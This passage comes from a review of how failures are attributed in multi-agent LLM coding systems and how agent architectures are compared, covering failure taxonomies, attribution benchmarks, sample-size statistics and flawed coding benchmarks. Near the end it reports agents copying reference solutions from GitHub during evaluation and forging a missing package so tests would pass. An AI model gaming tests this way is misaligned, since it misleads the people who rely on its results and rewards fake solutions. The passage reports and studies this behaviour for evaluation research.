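Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for catching the mistake and didn't, they attribute the failure to that agent. Suppose a reviewer had compared the plan with the owner's request and approved it. Zhang and colleagues would still attribute the failure to the planner, while Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the reviewer. Either answer could be useful to the shop, but a method that scores well by one rule may score badly by the other.

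Neither rule works well when two reasonable decisions conflict. When one agent returned the discount as 20 and another expected 0.2, changing either function would have fixed the checkout. Unless the annotator counts the lead's vague brief as the mistake, following the earliest-error rule means blaming whichever agent wrote its function first, even though neither convention was wrong.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

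An agreed list of failure types can make such judgements more consistent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 logs from five systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They started without categories, noted every failure they saw, compared notes, and continued until further logs showed no new kinds of failure.

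Three annotators then labelled five logs at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is high, but the annotators had just settled the definitions together, and the three rounds covered only 15 logs.

Cemri and colleagues' list has 14 failure modes in three categories. They used OpenAI's o1 model to label a larger set of 1,642 logs from seven systems. o1's agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77 when its prompt included labelled examples and 0.58 without them.

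| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; straying from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
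| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found in the logs, so they don't show what proportion of runs failed for each reason. Fewer of these failures clearly involve coordination than the category names suggest. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32.3 per cent of all failures, but 13.2 points of that come from agents acting against their own reasoning, which an agent can do alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which clearly require two agents, together make up less than 3 per cent of all failures. CooperBench's three causes are narrower because they all concern what one agent told, promised or asked another.

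A failure mode that appears in a log also may not be the reason the run failed. MetaGPT's agents disobeyed the task specification in 33.3 per cent of successful runs and only 16.7 per cent of failed ones. ChatDev's agents checked incorrectly in 20 per cent of successful runs and 25 per cent of failed ones. Agents failed to recognise when to stop only in failed runs, so Cemri and colleagues considered this failure mode especially dangerous. But each system ran only 30 times, and this failure mode occurred in just two runs per system.

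Later work has refined the list without changing this limitation. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 runs were enough to find all the broad categories, but finding nearly all the specific failures took 2,000 runs because some were so rare. Poor information sharing was among the rarest. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes software that derives a separate list for each multi-agent system from that system's logs, and keeps the list only if independent annotators apply it consistently to new logs.

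### Does code produce different failures?

The systems in MAST failed in 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks, but Cemri and colleagues warn against comparing these rates because the systems were tested on different tasks. ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs such as tic-tac-toe and chess, HyperAgent repaired faults in real projects, and Magentic-One answered questions that required browsing the web and reading files. A system that failed more often may still be better if its tasks were harder. The systems ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so current systems probably fail less often and may fail in different ways.

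MAST covers programming, mathematics and general tasks, but its only comparison that keeps the system and model the same is limited to school mathematics, general knowledge and olympiad problems. Runs on olympiad problems had more design failures than runs on school mathematics (1.19 per run against 0.53) and more verification failures (0.67 against 0.37), but slightly fewer misalignment failures (1.21 against 1.33). The mix of failures evidently depends on the task, but these results can't show whether code exposes different failures from other work.

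They also can't show whether failures surface sooner in code. The labels record which failures occurred in a run, but not the detection delay.

The programming logs show that agents that can run code don't always check it properly. Many checking agents were told to review the code thoroughly but only made sure that it compiled or had no leftover "to do" comments. One of ChatDev's chess programs passed such checks but had faults because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

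Changing a system and running it again gives better evidence of what caused a failure than a label does. Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. Clarifying the roles and letting only senior agents end a discussion raised success from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent, a gain of three tasks. A separate redesign raised it to 40.6 per cent, a gain of five tasks over the original. In that version, work continued until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. With so few additional tasks solved, chance may explain part of both gains. On a set of short programming problems that ChatDev already solved 89.6 per cent of the time, the two changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

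### Damaging one output at a time

Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, apply the same idea to individual pieces of a plan. They began by reading 100 failed runs of MetaGPT. In 83 of them, an agent had produced a flawed intermediate output, such as a wrong design. The other 17 had run out of rounds or stopped too early. When they corrected the flawed outputs by hand and ran MetaGPT again, 78 of the 83 failures disappeared.

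The group's work on the planner-coder gap suggests the opposite, since about three-quarters of the failures it examined followed a logically correct plan. The samples differ, though, because those failures arose when problems the systems could already solve were reworded. A flawed plan is also hard to distinguish from a correct one that explains too little. If adding an explanation to the plan makes the program work, one reader may blame the plan and another the coder.

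CAM, the framework that Lyu and colleagues built, avoids some of this judgement by testing each output. It divides what MetaGPT's agents write before the final code into 12 features, including the problem statement, the data structures, the programming language and the list of required packages. For each problem that MetaGPT solves, CAM then does the following:

1. A model rewrites one feature so that it contains a plausible error.
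2. CAM substitutes the damaged feature and runs MetaGPT again.
3. If the new code fails its tests, the feature was necessary for success.
4. If the code still passes, CAM records which other features changed.
5. CAM then damages two or more features together, up to five, starting with those that affect the most others.

A combination counts only if no smaller part of it is enough to make the code fail. CAM also skips combinations that earlier runs have made redundant, and it stops after at most 100 runs per problem. A feature's importance is

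FR(*f*) = (1/|*P*|) × Σ (1/|*S*|)²,

where *P* is the set of problems and the sum covers every combination *S* that includes feature *f*. Suppose damaging the data structures alone breaks one problem, and another fails only if the programming language is wrong as well. The data structures score (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625 and the programming language scores (0 + ¼)/2 = 0.125.

The researchers tested three models on four sets of programming problems, making 12 settings. The problem statement and the data structures were among the five most important features in all 12. The implementation approach was in the top five in 10 settings, while the list of output files and the knowledge shared between modules never reached it. Package requirements and similar features mattered more on problems from real projects, which depend more on outside code. CAM's rankings agreed well with those of two human annotators,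 and a trial with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave broadly the same pattern.

Some features mattered mainly in combination. In 78.8 per cent of the combinations that included the programming language, damaging the language alone had not been enough to cause a failure. Lyu and colleagues conclude that teams should check whether intermediate outputs fit together as well as whether each is correct. The advice is sensible, and the shop's discount functions illustrate it, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. CAM damaged both features, so it found that agents can often recover from one error but not from two, and did not test whether two correct outputs can clash.

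To see whether the rankings help with repairs, the researchers improved three features by hand in each of 216 failures, adding explanations and missing details.

| How they chose the three features | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| At random | 27.8% |
| The earliest | 36.6% |
| The longest | 39.4% |
| The highest-ranked by CAM | 73.6% |

Every row used the same effort per feature, so the choice of features made a large difference. But a person who clarifies the problem statement and the data structures may be solving much of the problem for the agents. The result shows where human help is most valuable, which isn't always where the original mistake was.

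CAM also ranks features across many problems, so the shop can't use it to find which step ruined a particular checkout. It does show how useful automatic tests are for this kind of research. Each setting took 8 to 12 hours and about 25 million tokens, and the tests judged every run. If the agents had been writing market reports, a reader would have had to judge every altered version.

### Asking a model to find the step

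To diagnose a single failure, a team could give the log to a model and ask what went wrong. When Lyu and colleagues did this with 100 failed MetaGPT runs, GPT-4o identified the responsible output in 41 per cent of them.

Zhang and colleagues had already turned the task into a benchmark, Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were answering questions that require web research and other tools, and none of the questions came from a coding benchmark. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers.

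*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent and the step need separate scores because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was the best way to find the agent and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Reading one step at a time was the best way to find the step, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for random guesses. On the longest logs, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

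The models did better at finding patterns across many runs. In the largest group of logs from a single system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A team may therefore be able to learn which agent to improve by combining many diagnoses, even if it can't trust any one of them.

Results have improved since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When with a method that models how errors spread from step to step. Finding the exact step was still much harder than finding the agent. Small leads on this benchmark mean little, because its two parts contain only 126 and 58 logs, according to *StepFinder* (2026).

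*CatchBench* (2026) describes a much larger successor, with 12,326 logs in which researchers planted the error. Planting errors removes the dispute over which step was to blame, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the successor's multi-agent logs because methods already find nearly all the errors in the single-agent ones. Dividing work among agents therefore seems to make errors harder to trace, at least when the errors are planted.

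### Are code logs easier to diagnose?

TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 220 failed runs from three systems and allows a rough comparison between code and other work. The Captain-Agent and Magentic-One runs involve research questions like those in Who&When, while the SWE-Agent runs involve fixing bugs in real software. An investigating agent first read the complete log. It could then also rerun the system from a suspected step to test what would have changed. The table shows how often it found the decisive step.

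| System | Work | Failures | Reading the log | With reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Research questions | 85 | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Magentic-One | Research questions | 91 | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| SWE-Agent | Code repair | 44 | 29.6% | 34.1% |

The code logs were no easier to diagnose. Reruns gave each system two more correct answers, and the percentage gain looks largest for code because SWE-Agent had fewer failures. The researchers treat SWE-Agent's planning and tool use as separate components, but it is a single agent, so the comparison doesn't cover teams of coding agents.

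The investigator in these tests knew the correct answer or the test results. Without this information, its accuracy from reading the log fell by 4 to 6 points on the research questions and by 2 points, or one failure, on code. A failed test therefore helped surprisingly little in locating the decisive step, perhaps because the investigator already knew the patch was wrong.

Information about what each agent had seen made a much larger difference. The investigator's step accuracy was 30 per cent with complete logs but 17 per cent when Chen and colleagues removed the agents' prompts and the description of the system, leaving only what the agents wrote. For the shop, the reduced log would contain the planner's plan but not the owner's request, so the investigator couldn't tell from it that the plan left out the quotes.

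Even experts often disagree about the decisive step. Before discussing their answers, TraceElephant's annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale similar to kappa. Some of the investigator's answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible.

### What saved versions and tests add

When a working feature breaks, code has the advantage that Git's `bisect` command can search the project's history for the cause. It tests a version halfway through, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats, so finding the first faulty commit among 1,000 takes about ten tests. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar search by asking GPT-4o which half of a log contained the mistake, and it reached the right step in 7 per cent of Magentic-One's failures. Git's search works better because running a test shows which half to discard at each stage, but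 it requires an earlier version that passed the test. The shop's checkout never handled made-to-order lamps, so no such version exists.

In that case, a team can replay the work with one change. It restores the files and the agents' contexts from before step 1, adds the missing sentence about quotes to the plan, and lets the other agents continue. If the test then passes, the omission was probably the cause, although one success could be luck. If the team ran each version ten times, and the original plan led to a working checkout three times and the corrected plan nine times, that would be fairly strong evidence that the omission was the cause.

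Researchers have begun to build such methods for agents, and *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes three. DoVer and AgentDebug change a suspected step and run the agent again, while TrajAudit uses the output of failed tests to guide its search. When Feng and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake behind 263 failures in their changing projects, they could compare the agents' actions with the changes to the code and the results of running it. One of their categories was a requirement that the user had stated but the agent had never implemented, which a reviewer can recognise only by reading both the conversation and the code.

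A replay can also lead a team to stop investigating too soon. If the shop changes only step 3, so that the checkout asks customers to request a quote whenever a price is missing, the test passes. The plan still doesn't mention quotes, and the next agent, which writes the invoices, will read the same plan. Somebody has to compare the plan with the owner's request to find the omission, and the repository may contain neither. A harness that saves every agent's prompt with each commit would make that comparison possible.

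## Using code tasks to compare agent architectures

A replay can show what went wrong in one run, but choosing between architectures requires scores from many runs. Premise 5 is that architectures differ in how many faults between agents they let through. A difference between two architectures' scores supports this premise only if the architectures explain it better than the tests, the model or chance do.

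### What the score should respond to

A benchmark is quality-sensitive if small faults in the work measurably lower the score. Suppose two teams of agents build the online shop's checkout, and one team forgets to charge for gift wrapping. Both versions pass a test that only opens the checkout, but the faulty one fails a test that orders a wrapped €50 basket with the discount code SPRING and checks that the total is €43.

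The benchmark should also ignore harmless differences. If one team consistently stores the discount as 20 and the other consistently stores it as 0.2, customers who use SPRING pay €40 for a €50 basket either way. A test that requires `find_discount("SPRING")` to return 20 would fail the second team even though its prices are correct, while a test of the final price would pass both.

Finally, the benchmark has to separate the architecture's effect from the model's ability, because a strong model in a poor architecture can easily beat a weak model in a good one. Researchers usually do this by comparing a team of agents with a single agent that runs the same model.

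### The coordination gap and the share retained

If one agent completes a share S₁ of the tasks and a team completes S₂, then

coordination gap = S₁ − S₂

share retained = S₂ / S₁

One GPT-5 agent completed 315 of CooperBench's 652 tasks, and a pair completed 183. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, and the pair completed 58 per cent as many tasks as the single agent. With the weaker Qwen3-Coder, one agent completed 141 tasks and a pair completed 87, a gap of 8 points and a ratio of 62 per cent. Qwen3-Coder coordinates much better than GPT-5 when judged by the gap, but about equally well when judged by the ratio.

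The gap favours weak models because an agent that completes 22 per cent of the tasks alone can't lose more than 22 points. The share retained doesn't have this bias, but it becomes unstable when the single agent rarely succeeds. The weakest model in that experiment completed 41 tasks alone, so five more or fewer successes for the pair would change the share retained by 12 points.

The safest way to compare two architectures is to report both success rates. In summarising CooperBench, *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes cooperating agents as about 30 per cent less successful. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether that means a fall from, say, 50 to 35 per cent or from 50 to 20.

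### How scoring creates sensitivity

If each task has 20 tests and an architecture passes each test independently with probability *p*, it passes all 20 with probability *p*²⁰.

| Success per test | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Two architectures that pass 97 and 99 per cent of tests are 2 points apart if the benchmark counts tests and 28 points apart if it counts complete tasks. The code is the same whichever way the benchmark counts, so the scoring rule creates much of the apparent difference.

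All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite effect on weak systems, because it hides the differences between them. *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising agents that write whole Python libraries from a description. Its own system passed an average of 48.2 per cent of the tests and an older one passed 43.3 per cent, but no system completed any task, so all of them would have scored zero if only complete tasks had counted.

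In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents built 17 web products through a series of feature requests, and a browser agent then worked through 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98 per cent of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 per cent of builds. If each product had 32 independent plans, a 98 per cent success rate per plan would give a fully working product in 52 per cent of builds. The real figure can be higher because failures tend to cluster in the same builds and products have different numbers of plans.

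Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3 to 53 per cent. If each product had 32 independent plans, raising each plan's success rate from 90 to 98 per cent would produce that rise. The rise matters a great deal to someone who wants a finished product, but it doesn't mean the newest model makes better decisions 50 per cent more often.

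All-or-nothing scoring is right when the user needs every part to work. A checkout that passes 19 of 20 tests but charges minus €950 is useless, yet partial scoring would give it 95 per cent. All-or-nothing scoring is misleading when the parts are useful separately, when tasks differ greatly in size, or when some tests are wrong. If 1 per cent of tests reject correct code, about 18 per cent of tasks with 20 tests become impossible to pass.

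Partial scores can also mislead because tests often overlap. One missing import can fail all 20 tests, while a wrong price may fail only one, so the number of failed tests is a poor measure of a fault's severity. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving weighted points for many criteria but scoring a solution zero if it fails a blocking criterion. For the shop, the correct total could be a blocking criterion and the invoice layout an ordinary one.

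### How many tasks are enough

Suppose architecture A completes 25 per cent of its tasks and architecture B completes 35 per cent. With *n* independent tasks for each, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random variation) is

√(0.25 × 0.75/*n* + 0.35 × 0.65/*n*).

For 100 tasks the standard error is 6.4 points, so the 10-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good architectures would differ by at least that much roughly one time in eight. For 652 tasks the standard error is 2.5 points, so the difference is about 4 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

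But tasks that share a repository are not independent, because a library that confuses an agent in one task is likely to confuse it in others. CooperBench's 652 tasks come from only 34 pools of features, an average of 19 per pool. Statisticians allow for this clustering by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With *m* = 19 and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the 652 tasks provide as much information as 142 independent ones, and the difference shrinks from 4 standard errors to about 1.8.

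Giving both architectures the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing outcomes task by task, because the matched differences vary less than the two separate scores. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, both architectures complete 20, only A completes 5 and only B completes 15. The totals are 25 and 35, and the paired comparison uses only the 20 tasks that one architecture completes and the other doesn't. If A and B were equally good, each would win about half of those, and the difference between their wins would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The observed difference of 10 is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, compared with 1.5 if the two scores were treated as independent.

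Small gains take far more tasks to detect than large ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 35 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 330 independent tasks per architecture. Detecting a rise from 25 to 28 per cent takes about 3,400, and few coding benchmarks are that large.

Runs of the same task vary too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 real software tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent was mostly variation in how individual runs turned out. Each combination of model and harness had only one counted attempt per task, so some of this variation may reflect models that are consistently bad at certain tasks. Repeated runs would separate this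 from luck.

Most combinations of model and harness completed more than 95 per cent of the tasks, so changing the harness could make little difference. For Inkling, the weakest of the three models, the best and worst harnesses were 7.5 percentage points apart. Even so, if a researcher runs two architectures once each on a few dozen tasks, any difference between their scores will be mostly due to chance.

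### What to hold constant

The following controls help to show that the architecture caused a difference.

| Control | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Same model | A stronger model looks like a better architecture |
| Same plan | One team wins because its lead happened to divide the job better |
| Same token budget | One team wins because it could make more attempts |
| Single-agent baseline | The better of two teams looks useful although one agent would beat both |
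| Full-information baseline | A task that is too hard looks like a failure to communicate |
| Same tests in every condition | An agent's ordinary bug looks like a clash between agents |
| Repeated runs | A lucky run looks like a better design |

Two studies show why full-information baselines and equal tests matter. In SWE-CoWork, the full-information baseline ruled out poor communication as the reason so few assignments were completed. In an early version of STALE, unequal tests made interference appear where there was none.

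The shared plan is the most debatable control. The AECP study gave every team the same plan and division of work, which made it easier to isolate the effect of communication. But dividing the work is part of an architecture. If a lead agent's main strength is planning, giving its plan to every team removes the advantage the comparison should measure. A study can run one version with a shared plan and another in which each team makes its own.

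A "same budget" can also mean either the same total number of model calls or the same number of trial runs. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic under both definitions. With equal model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.80). With equal trial runs, which gave the team two to three times the computation, they tied at 0.739.

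The size of the budget also matters. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, reviewed in *PACE* (2026), multi-agent systems led by 0.077 when each side had 100 thinking tokens, because that limit cut the single agent off mid-reasoning. The single agent led from 500 tokens upwards. Testing only the smallest budget would therefore have given the wrong conclusion, even though both sides had the same limit.

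*PACE* also pools results from several studies, not all of them on code. When the single model could make several attempts, multi-agent systems scored higher in only 24 per cent of 360 comparisons, and averaged 0.051 lower overall. When researchers controlled thinking tokens or the number of rounds, the average deficit was 0.012 across 114 comparisons. A multi-agent system's win over a single attempt is therefore weak evidence for its architecture, although these averages combine very different designs and don't show that every multi-agent system is worse. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), studies that favour multi-agent systems have seldom matched the computation used by the systems they compare.

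### What subagents add at equal cost

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) is the most informative comparison on large coding jobs. The researchers compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to as many as 20 subagents. Each task was to build a whole program or library, which leaves more work to divide than fixing one bug. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten at each difficulty level, and recorded how the score rose with time and cost.

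The gain from subagents was small. The team passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than the single agent, but its runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent scored at least as well as the team. This held across three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models, and a smaller replication with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar results.

The gain was larger on hard tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark that gives the agent a working copy of the program it has to rebuild. On one of these tasks, a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped after its own checks passed and scored 47 per cent on the hidden tests, while an agent with subagents scored 77 per cent. This looks like strong evidence for the multi-agent architecture.

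Lyu, Yin and Zhang then gave the single agent a short instruction to try the original program's commands and record the results before writing any code. Its score on atlas rose to 75 per cent. Most of the team's advantage had come from checking more, which one agent could also do at a fraction of the cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88 per cent without the instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

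Some of the advantage did seem to come from dividing the work. In runs of up to 20 hours on three hard tasks, teams eventually overtook single agents at equal cost, except where the team's code broke. Restarting a single agent with an empty conversation sped up its early progress, so part of a subagent's value is its fresh context. Teams also wrote more modular code. On one task, the single agent put nearly all its code in one file and finished clearly behind, but where it wrote its own modules, the gap was small or reversed. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

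The experiment partly supports premise 5. The two arrangements let through different numbers of faults, but the "multi-agent" arrangement changed several things at once, and the change that mattered most on hard tasks did not require a second agent. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) also found that single agents performed about as well as multi-agent systems, and sometimes better, on code review, which is a smaller kind of job.

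### Roles at repository scale

*An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent et al., July 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about teams, but with weaker controls. The researchers chose 12 Java projects from the 1,000 most popular created on GitHub in 2025, three from each of four levels of complexity. GPT-5 turned each project's documentation into a list of requirements, which the researchers checked for leaked details of the code.

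They then compared three ways of building the project from those requirements, all with GPT-5:

- GPT-5 wrote the code directly.
- A planner divided the job into tasks and created agents with suitable roles, such as architect or developer. The agents worked in sequence, and each passed a summary of its work to the next.
- A similar team added a review loop. An agent compared the code with the requirements, and the planner assigned repairs for up to ten rounds.

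The researchers ran each arrangement five times per project. The table shows the averages, with costs given as a range across the four complexity levels.

| | GPT-5 alone | Sequential roles | Roles with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated classes that compiled | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Similarity to the developers' code (JPlag) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Original scenarios represented | 61% | 55% | 78% |
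| Cost per project | $0.20–0.28 | $0.71–1.40 | $0.56–1.05 |

The team with a review loop scored best on all three measures of quality, but none of these measures shows that a program works. The original projects' tests couldn't run on the new code because the agents had chosen different names and interfaces. JPlag, a plagiarism detector, measures how closely the new code resembles the original. The researchers matched each generated class with the most similar original class, so leaving classes out doesn't lower the score. A correct program could also score badly if its design differed from the original.

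The scenarios are more informative about missing features, but models judged whether the code appeared to address a requirement. On the most complex projects, the review team wrote about 1 per cent as much code as the developers had, yet the models found 72 per cent of the original scenarios in the review team's code. Donato and colleagues warn that a matched scenario doesn't imply correct behaviour.

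The compile rate is the most objective of the three measures, and it fell when the researchers added roles without a review loop. The failures included missing imports and mismatched functions, as one would expect when agents receive only summaries of each other's work. But GPT-5 alone also produced many classes that didn't compile, so the handovers can't be the only cause. The review agent only read the code and had no compiler errors to work from.

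The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the roles. The review team used roughly three to four times as many tokens as GPT-5 alone, which had no chance to revise its work. A fairer baseline would let one agent use the same number of tokens to review and repair its own code. The two teams also differed in more than the review loop, because the team with the loop ran on a different platform, ChatDev 2.0. The study is good evidence that this review team produced better-looking drafts than one pass by GPT-5, but much weaker evidence that the roles were the reason.

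### If one agent can finish the task

Measuring the coordination gap requires tasks that a single agent can finish at least some of the time. If S₁ is zero, a team cannot do worse than the single agent, and its failures could just mean that the task is too hard. But if one agent can finish the task, there may be no reason to use a team.

Such tasks still measure how much dividing the work hurts performance. CooperBench's features are small enough for one agent, so when two agents succeed less often, a lack of skill or context is unlikely to be the reason. But these tasks don't measure how much a team might help with a job that is too large for one context or too slow to do in sequence.

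A ranking based only on these tasks therefore favours architectures that divide the work least. In ParallACT, some pairs solved their coordination problem by letting one agent do both jobs, and agents that took turns did nearly as well as a single agent. Either approach is sensible for two small features. For a project that takes a single agent a month, the best architecture might be one that scores a few points lower because of coordination problems but finishes in a week.

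Other jobs must be divided between agents. Two developers may not know about each other's requests, or one agent may have permission to read customer records while another does not. A single agent with access to everything then provides a full-information baseline, although nobody could use it in practice. The task still tests coordination even if a single agent could do it in the laboratory, because the real job would need more than one.

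For jobs that are too large for one agent, partial scores and plots of score against resources used are more useful than the difference in completed tasks. They can show whether a team gets further than a single agent with the same resources when neither finishes.

### When the tests are wrong

A careful comparison can still produce the wrong ranking if the benchmark grades correct work as faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. It grades each patch with tests from the change that originally resolved the problem. OpenAI had three engineers screen each task before releasing the set in 2024.

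OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

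The audit covered only difficult tasks, so 59.4 per cent is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But 82 broken tasks out of 500 limit how high an honest score can be, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI also found contamination: tasks or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain tasks or their original fixes. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that an equally skilled model without that memorized name would fail. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

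Contamination could distort comparisons between architectures as well as between models. A single agent that recognises a task from its training data can recall the whole fix, while agents that each see only a fragment may not recognise it. The single agent would then appear to coordinate better when it had only remembered more. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its new recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 27.4 per cent broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 per cent. The faults included tests that were too strict, misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete work pass.

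### How wrong tests change a ranking

Broken tasks that every architecture fails shrink the measured differences between architectures. If 30 per cent of tasks are impossible, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. The ranking stays the same in that case, but it can change if the tests pass one architecture's harmless choices and fail another's.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how many coding benchmark tasks have tests that would reject some reasonable correct solution. Two models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both judged that it had this problem. They flagged 23 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro. On a set of tasks with known answers, the pair found 89 per cent of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the good ones.

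The researchers then had a model loosen the tests of flagged Verified tasks, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the new tests, 61 per cent passed. If all of these patches were correct, 28 of the 30 leading systems would change rank, some by up to ten places.

That is an upper limit, because looser tests also let some wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and the patches the researchers inspected often missed a related case. Still, the difference between 61 and 29 per cent is large enough that many of the original failures were probably correct solutions.

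Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a Django task in which the code must convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. When the researchers strengthened the tests across the benchmark, about a fifth of the leading systems' previously passing patches failed, and all 30 systems changed rank.

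### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues published a revised SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. They repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89 and kept 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that automated audits had flagged. When an instruction left out something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

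They also restricted agents' internet access and changed how the benchmark grades patches. With open access, one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up after the researchers blocked the site. The revised benchmark lets agents connect only to the model itself. It also applies each patch to a clean copy of the project before grading, because some agents that couldn't download a missing package had forged one on the machine where the tests ran. This loophole would also matter in training, because rewarding a model for passing tests would reward the forgery as much as a real solution.

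The repairs made the scores more trustworthy but left little room to compare the best systems. Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks, so an architecture that prevented every remaining fault could add only 0.6 percentage points. Dan and colleagues therefore provide a set of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. This wider range is useful for comparing weaker models, but the difference between 98.0 and 90.2 per cent among the strongest is four tasks.

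## Whether results from code tasks hold for other work

Suppose the shop's owner has compared several teams of agents on the checkout, and now wants agents to plan deliveries, answer customers and write a market report. Premise 6 is that the teams' ranking on code will hold for these jobs too. The coding results might at least show which failures to expect, but each job may need a different architecture even if teams fail for the same reasons in every kind of work.

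### The same failures without code

The main causes of failure in CooperBench, such as broken promises and ignored announcements, don't depend on code. Two agents planning a sale could fail in the same way if one promises to book extra couriers and forgets, while the other advertises next-day delivery.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in four simulated settings where several users compete for a shared resource. It compared a single agent serving every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Three of the settings make up the MAMUBench benchmark. The fourth, a queue of code changes waiting to be merged, is the only one about software development. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could message each other.

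| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team | A remedy that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
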